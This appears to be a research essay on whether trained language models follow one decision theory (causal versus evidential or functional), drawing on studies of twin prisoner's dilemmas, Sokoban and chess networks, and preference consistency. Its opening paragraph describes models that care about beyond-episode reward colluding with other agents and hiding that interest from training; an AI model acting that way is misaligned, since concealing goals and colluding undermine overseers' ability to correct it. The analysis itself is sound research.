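Mallen's post for Redwood Research (2026) argues that a model that seeks reward on the current episode will probably generalise towards CDT. If such a model gave up reward on this episode because its choice was evidence that copies in other episodes would do the same, training would weaken that tendency, because only this episode's reward reinforces its current actions. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a post from March 2026, argues that models that care about reward beyond the current episode may collude with other agents in training and lose reward by doing so. This would lead them either to hide their interest in beyond-episode reward or to lose it.

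A reader of Mallen's post pointed out a gap in the argument. A model could follow FDT and still defect throughout training if it reasoned that its actions would provide evidence about its environment only after release. Its behaviour in training would be identical to a CDT agent's, so selection can't distinguish the two, and the forecast again depends on the prior.

Developers who train agents to solve problems together may reward each agent for the team's total score. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players' combined score is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds one point whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent that wants a high total will cooperate. This training makes cooperation more common without favouring EDT over CDT.

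Readers of the Kimi note disagreed about what a model would learn from such training. One expected it to reverse the effect seen in Kimi, since EDT, FDT and UDT are the main theories supporting cooperation with a twin that a model has already learned. Another suggested that the model might just learn to consider each problem from its developer's point of view, which would produce cooperation in training but could lead to different choices elsewhere.

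How a training setup grades choices can matter as much as which game it uses. Suppose an agent is trained on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, where the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing and the other box holds $1,000. A grader that opens the boxes and counts the money reinforces two-boxing, the causal choice, because taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more than taking one with the same contents. A grader that sees only the agent's choice and estimates the payoff from it reinforces one-boxing, the evidential choice, because it credits one-boxing with $990,000 and two-boxing with $11,000.

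*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that get their reward from an overseer. A comment on *Language models can be utility maximising agents* describes a similar way to build an EDT agent, in which developers train a model to predict utility from the action it observes, then choose the action with the highest prediction. This is relevant to current systems because developers often use one AI model to grade another, and the grader may not know the actual outcome.

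### Agents that predict their own actions

The learners discussed so far change their behaviour according to past rewards. An agent can instead choose by predicting the future, and its choices depend on whether it includes itself in the prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) compares two kinds of Bayesian agent that differ in this.

The standard kind of agent has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate from that environment. Earlier work showed that when such agents play a repeated game, and each agent's hypotheses include the truth, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once is mutual defection, even between twins.

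Meulemans and colleagues call the other kind an embedded agent. It has beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions and observations. What it learns about itself can then change its beliefs about others. If it thinks another agent resembles it, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate. It therefore chooses as EDT recommends and cooperates with an exact copy.

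These agents also reach a different kind of equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to approximately this state if their hypotheses include the true universe. The agents' behaviour reflects how similar they really are only under further conditions.

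In this theory, description length determines a prior over universes rather than over decision procedures. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the second agent's description can reuse much of the first's. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, two unrelated agents take 2,000, while an agent and its copy might take 1,010. A simplicity prior would then favour the universe with the copy by a factor of 2^990. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with Solomonoff's prior always treats its own policy as carrying some information about its environment.

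A preference for short descriptions can therefore lead to evidential choices even if EDT's program is no shorter than CDT's. But this result concerns an idealised agent's beliefs, and gradient descent might not produce anything like that agent. Meulemans and colleagues propose their theory as a model of agents built on language models, which also predict actions and observations together. But they note that developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point, then train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Kimi's training followed this pattern and made the model more sympathetic to CDT. If developers had instead used the original model to predict the result of each move and picked the move with the best predicted result, the resulting agent might have cooperated.

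### Models that prefer FDT

The Kimi researchers also asked two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for their favourite decision theory. Each named FDT in all 100 of its samples, though Fable often added that it prefers the wider family of theories popular on LessWrong. Most of Kimi's answers that rejected CDT also favoured FDT or UDT over EDT.

These answers are hard to explain by description length, because FDT is the least formalised of the main options and has no agreed program whose length could be measured. The models' training text contains many arguments for FDT, and later training may have made the models more likely to endorse those arguments. Either explanation seems more likely than a bias towards short programs, but the researchers didn't test them.

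A model that names functional decision theory (FDT) may use a different procedure when it acts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that machine learning models can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Similarly, a model could answer "FDT" because the question resembles online discussions in which that answer is popular.

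One reader of the Kimi note saw a conflict between the theory that reinforcement learning should push models towards causal behaviour and the finding that more capable models express less sympathy for CDT. The reader thought that either the training of leading models lacks this push or their statements no longer match their behaviour. Someone who helped develop DTBench favoured the first explanation and took the results as evidence that AI companies don't yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. To find out which explanation was right, the reader wanted a benchmark that records what models choose in actual decision environments, and predicted that their choices would mostly agree with FDT.

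## Whether a network has one decision procedure

Even if a benchmark showed that a model's choices mostly agree with FDT, the model might not decide by FDT, or by any single procedure. The argument from description length assumes that a trained network has one rule of choice, whose length can then count for or against it. Having one procedure can mean at least three things:

- A single rule predicts the network's choices across contexts. An observer who worked out the rule from market games could use it to predict the network's choice in Newcomb's problem.
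- The network reuses a single computation. The same part of it works out what to do in the market game and in Newcomb's problem.
- Training carries over. If developers change how the network chooses in one context, its choices in other contexts change too.

A network can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose it has ten separate circuits, one for each type of problem on which CDT and EDT disagree, and all ten happen to give the causal answer. CDT then predicts every choice, but the circuits share nothing, and retraining one could leave the other nine unchanged. Another network might calculate causal expected values in one place for every problem, but have later layers that override the result whenever the other player is a copy. CDT then doesn't predict all of the network's choices, even though the network reuses one computation across problems.

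The description-length argument depends most on reuse. A short rule saves capacity because the network stores it once and applies it everywhere. If the network has ten circuits instead, the relevant length is their total, and CDT's short program may not describe any of them.

### The case for a single procedure

The main argument for a single procedure is itself an argument from description length. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argue that some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and that one way to compress it is to store a search for good actions instead of the right action for every input. The search can also work out details of its situation as it runs, so the network needn't store them in advance. Alignment researcher John Wentworth puts the point more strongly in a passage quoted in Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner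 search*, where he says an explicit search with a simple objective is so much more compact than "a spread of situationally-activated computations" that we can probably rule out the spread.

The search is more compact than separate learned responses only if the network has to handle enough kinds of situation, as in Hubinger's comparison of a learner with a lookup table. Suppose the search takes 1,000 bits, plus 10 bits to describe each kind of situation in terms the search can use, while a separate learned response takes 30 bits for each kind. The totals are equal at 50 kinds, but at 1,000 kinds the search takes 11,000 bits and the separate responses take 30,000. Language models handle a very wide range of tasks, which helps Wentworth's case.

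But a network can have a general search and still treat its twin as a special case. A 30-bit response for twin games would add less than 0.3% to the 11,000 bits. Compactness could therefore explain why the network has a general search, but it wouldn't show that the search determines how the network treats its twin.

Wentworth and Vendrov also use "search" differently. Vendrov uses it only for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best one. Wentworth means any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He calls listing every action and checking its consequences a wildly inefficient way to do this, and observes that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. In Wentworth's sense, a network that searches is similar to one that reuses a single computation, so evidence that a network doesn't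 list its options doesn't count against his view.

An AI that can think about its own choices might also make them more uniform. Suppose it notices that it cooperates with a copy when they set prices but defects when they write haiku. It may look for a principle that covers both cases and change whichever choice doesn't fit, as philosophers do with their intuitions. This is compatible with Mallen's suggestion that reflection could be the main cause of an AI's motivations. One commenter on Vendrov's post argues that most short programs that produce a given behaviour are not coherent decision-makers. The commenter expects properly explicit search only after an AI has done its own research on decision theory and used it to build a successor.

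The argument from reflection holds even if training doesn't favour short procedures, but it weakens any forecast based on their length. The outcome of reflection would depend on which arguments the AI found convincing and which of its conflicting choices it gave up. The AI might prefer simpler theories, but it would be judging how simple they are when stated in words, which may not match how few parameters they take up.

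### Limited computation, goal slots and reinforced habits

Vendrov accepts that searches tend to be short programs, but denies that training selects for short programs strongly enough to matter. Human programmers favour short programs because a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's. But the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which would be too slow for a long list. Gradient descent adjusts a network that has a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a network that runs 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. If evaluating one plan took a million of these operations, the network could evaluate at most 5,000 plans, even if it did nothing else. A network that chose a good action without searching might earn more reward. Vendrov thinks training may well produce a diffuse bundle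 of heuristics instead of a search.

This conclusion depends on how weak the bias towards short descriptions is. In the comments, Vendrov calls it infinitesimal for a network consisting of one square matrix, because almost every random matrix lacks special structure that would shorten its description. The bias was much stronger in the experiments on functions of seven inputs. Vendrov could still be right, since the argument requires only that the need to save computation outweigh the bias.

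Vendrov also notes that the argument covers only inner search. A network might learn to control things as a thermostat does, by comparing the actual state with a target and acting on the difference. A thermostat considers no alternatives, but a single mechanism produces everything it does, and its behavior can be predicted from one rule. So a network without inner search could still have a single decision procedure. Vendrov adds that a future training method could select for compactness if it had a bottleneck like the genome, which is too small to store everything an animal does.

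In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue against "goal realism", the view that an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that an AI just learns many heuristics that are active in different contexts, which people may or may not find it useful to summarise as a goal. A reductionist about decision procedures would similarly treat "this network follows CDT" as a summary of the network's choices, which could be true only in the sense that a single rule predicts them.

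Belrose and Pope also argue that goal slots are inefficient. Networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than ones assembled from separately trained modules. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal.

Like Wentworth's argument, this one is about capacity, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Wentworth expects general machinery to save space by replacing many special responses, while Millidge expects it to waste space on abilities that the network never uses. In the example with 1,000-bit searches, general machinery saves space only if there are more than 50 kinds of situation. Even a network with very broad training needs to handle only the goals that came up in training, so a slot that accepts any goal remains hard to justify.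 The same applies to a slot for decision rules, since ordinary tasks never require a network to swap CDT for EDT.

A network with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The result depends on both the classifier and the plans the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than plot to prevent lawsuits. Similarly, a network could contain a part that scores options by causal expected value and still cooperate with its twin, if the part that proposes options never proposes defecting.

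Belrose and Pope compare goal realism to a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it would do equally well by aiming at little black dots, since the dots in its environment are usually flies. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine which the frog is after. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner goal to determine, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the animal is likely to meet. This is a good answer about frogs, but it is less helpful for forecasting what a network will do in a twin game, which ordinary training doesn't include. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody knows which learned patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

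Reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect contextual heuristics, because the computations it strengthens may be active only in certain situations, like a circuit for grabbing nearby trash. This argument doesn't rely on description length, but a bias towards compact solutions could still affect which circuits form. For example, an AI rewarded for grabbing trash in kitchens and in parks might develop one circuit for both places or a separate one for each, and that bias could determine which.

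### Planning and heuristics inside networks

Researchers can look for reused computations directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how one network plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless move can make a level impossible. The network was trained by reinforcement learning to solve levels, with no instruction to plan, yet it stores plans in "path channels", which are grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means a box there will go right.

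The network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so an alternative can emerge. If there are two alternative paths for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

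This is strong evidence that a network can reuse one planning computation, but some of the reuse comes from the architecture, which applies the same weights to every square and repeats the same layers several times. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary signs of similar two-way planning in a different network with 24 blocks of layers. Blocks like these normally have their own weights, so such a network would have to learn the path-extending step several times, and each repetition would make a description of the network longer.

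Taufeeque and colleagues describe the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, but the network has no separate place where its goal is stored. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the path channels don't record a plan's length. The network usually picks shorter paths because they tend to connect a box to a target sooner. This preference comes from how the network plans, so nobody could reverse it by replacing a stored goal. Wentworth's expectation of general planning and Belrose and Pope's doubts about separable goals both hold for this network.

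Chess provides a test of Vendrov's expectations. In the comments on the 2022 post, Vendrov tentatively expected that AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests chess moves, did no searching when used alone. Leela Chess Zero has a similar network that learns to predict the moves a separate search program will favour. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela's network represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. It uses similar mechanisms for different future moves, but how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

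Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, developed a way to read off the network's top-ranked move at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these cases. In 97.0% of them, the network's own estimate of who would win was more favorable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

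In these puzzles, the winning move usually led to a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they changed the activity in one late layer so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. The training objective did not cause these errors, because the search program would have put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the correct move if these positions had come up in training. The preference for safe play presumably worked well in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

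Even if a network reuses one computation across many decisions, a single rule may not predict its choices. For example, a language model might calculate causal expected value but also have a learned habit of giving cooperative answers, which overrides the calculation whenever the other player is a copy of the model. A description-length argument that counted only the calculation would leave out the habit that determined the choice in those cases.

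Earlier work on arithmetic found hardly any reuse. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models did basic sums and found a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and many such neurons together accounted for most of the correct answers. For 47 + 35, for example, some neurons might boost answers between 75 and 90 and others might boost answers ending in 2, so 82 is the only answer boosted by both.

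Addition has a very short program and language models see many sums, yet training produced a collection of partial rules instead. This is a problem for the argument from description length. An observer who saw only the correct answers would correctly say that one rule predicted them, but the length of that rule would not be the length of anything in the network. No comparable study has traced how a language model chooses in a twin game.

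### How models treat a similar opponent

Behavioural experiments can test whether a single rule predicts a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2 points and mutual defection paid 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. This is the game in the Kimi note with one point added to every payoff. They told each model to maximise its own points, and that the other agent had the same information and decision-making X% similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each level.

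Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and it never cooperated above that. The much older GPT-4o mixed both choices at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

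An evidential calculation explains some of this. Suppose a model takes "60% similar" to mean that the other player has a 60% chance of copying its choice and will otherwise defect. With similarity s, cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so the model should cooperate when s is above 50%. If the model instead assumes that a player who doesn't copy it does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 2s but defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the models' written reasoning, though the first was much more common.

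The calculation also predicts how changes to the payoffs affect some models. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the thresholds, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Adding 3 points to both the reward for mutual cooperation (from 2 to 5) and the reward for exploiting a cooperator lowers the 50% threshold to 20%. With larger rewards like these, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at between 10% and 30% similarity.

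The pattern did not hold under other changes to the experiment. In one version, the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentages, so that the prompts still carried the same information. In another, three players each decided whether to contribute to a common pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally.

| Model | "Similar" | "Different" or "dissimilar" | Three players |
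|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full cooperation at high similarity | Largely unchanged | High cooperation from 60% similarity |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full cooperation at high similarity | Slightly less cooperation | Never above 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Full cooperation at high similarity | Cooperates only at 0% difference | Never above 42%, and only at 100% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% | Always defects | Always defects |

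Kundu and colleagues note that if two other players are each 50% similar, there is only a 25% chance that both will copy a decision to contribute. This may explain why models became more cautious, but it doesn't justify the caution. A player who contributes loses half a unit after getting its own share back, and gains half a unit for each other player who copies the contribution. With similarity s, the expected gain is s − 0.5, so the threshold is still 50%. For a model that expects the others to do the opposite when they don't match, the threshold also stays the same, at 75%. A model that applied either calculation consistently would have switched at the same point in both games. DeepSeek and Gemma did not, so a rule that predicts their choices with one opponent fails with two.

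The models also responded to uninformative mentions of similarity. In some prompts, Kundu and colleagues said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An EDT agent should ignore such a score because it isn't evidence of how the other player will choose. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as noise, though at 100% similarity DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score was unavailable. A learned response to talk of similarity would explain these choices better than a calculation would.

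Another language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every level of similarity. Reasoning that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. If the written reasons reflect the real ones, these results are evidence against one of the four explanations for cooperating with a copy, that the model cares about the copy's points.

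Some models gave opposite arguments in response to the same prompt. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku compared an expected 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In another, it noted that defecting is better whatever the other player does, concluded that both players would see this, and defected. At 100% similarity, Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini both argued that since the players reason identically, both will defect. Haiku seems to have learned both the causal and the evidential argument, and the similarity score seems to affect which one it uses.

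Kundu and colleagues did not retrain the models or examine their internal workings. Their results are therefore evidence about whether one rule predicts a model's choices, but not about whether the models reuse a computation or whether training would carry over.

### Consistency in preferences and errors

Recent models follow a single rule more closely when they choose between gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 preferred the sure amount once it exceeded about 7.6 tokens. This threshold was 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. A result of 9.5 is as close to indifference at 10 as a test in whole tokens can show. Newer GPT models also changed their answers less when the question's format changed.

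Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate the expected value. Older models came closer to the expected value when the format made it easier to calculate, for example when they could write out their reasoning first. If so, one rule predicts many of the newer models' choices, and those models may be reusing a single computation.

The rule has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty when it was worth $10 million. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% at the lower stakes and 15% at the higher. It was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one scenario, a gamble over how many decisions the model could make without human review, Opus 5 declined to treat its own autonomy as something to maximise, while GPT-5.6 Sol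 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average.

A model can also be steady within each context while following different rules in different contexts. Some scenarios stated that a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, would follow if a number fell too low. In these scenarios, some models made choices that were far from the expected value, but the choices hardly changed when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the question. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is steady whenever the scenario lets it commit to one norm, whatever the norm is.

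None of these gambles can distinguish CDT from EDT, because the outcome of a coin toss neither depends on the model's choice nor correlates with it. A model could therefore maximise expected value in every such gamble and still have no consistent way of making decisions that involve a copy of itself.

The evidence from preferences over outcomes is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and found that the answers fitted a single utility scale, more closely in larger models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version with five models and 50 outcomes, but also asked the questions as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The overall order of the outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed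 rank between at least two of them. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

These shifts could make a model's choices inconsistent even if its decision procedure never changed. In the twin game, a CDT agent cooperates if it values each of its copy's points at more than half of one of its own. If it valued them at 0.3 of its own in one context and 0.74 (2.47 times as much) in another, it would defect in the first and cooperate in the second, following CDT both times. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or the models were guessing what each kind of reader would expect.

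Models' judgements about other people's preferences are inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. For choices between earlier and later rewards, consistency varies by model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models and eight framings of the choice. Some models' preference for the long-term option changed by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others' barely changed.

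Consistent answers may also have little to do with what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which concerns the gap between measured utilities and observed behaviour, cites work in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A rule that predicts a model's stated preferences may therefore fail to predict its actions.

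*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias (making the same mistake every time) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). It defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is "cooperate" and a model gives it with probability p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the total error is 1 − p and the error-incoherence is p. If cooperation were the right answer at 80% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini's errors would be 0% incoherent and Claude Haiku's would be 70% incoherent.

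The study takes its name from the theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In a synthetic test, variance became the main source of error as models grew. Newer models may nevertheless be steadier about gambles because a choice between two gambles has a simple formula that a better model can learn to apply, while most complicated tasks have no such formula. Low variance in one context would show only that a model behaves consistently there, and it could still have a different habit for every context.

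### Whether training carries over

Fewer experiments test whether a change in one context spreads to others. The clearest evidence comes from Kimi K2.6, where training on twin games alone also changed answers about predictors and stag hunts. However, this may reflect a change in how the model evaluates causal decision theory rather than a shared computation for making choices.

The experiments on game-playing networks show how a single change can spread through a shared mechanism. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the path-extending weights in the Sokoban network, the change affected planning across the whole board. Sandmann and colleagues made the chess network less responsive to the opponent's threats. It then solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had solved before. Both teams made their changes by hand, so ordinary training might have produced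 a narrower adjustment that fixed some positions and left the rest unchanged.

Carry-over would make mixed answers to the ten types of problem less likely than if all 1,024 patterns were equally likely. But carry-over in Kimi was far from complete, so mixed patterns are still plausible. Researchers could measure carry-over by training each copy of a model on a different type of problem, then testing it on the other nine. They would need to record each copy's choices as well as its opinions.
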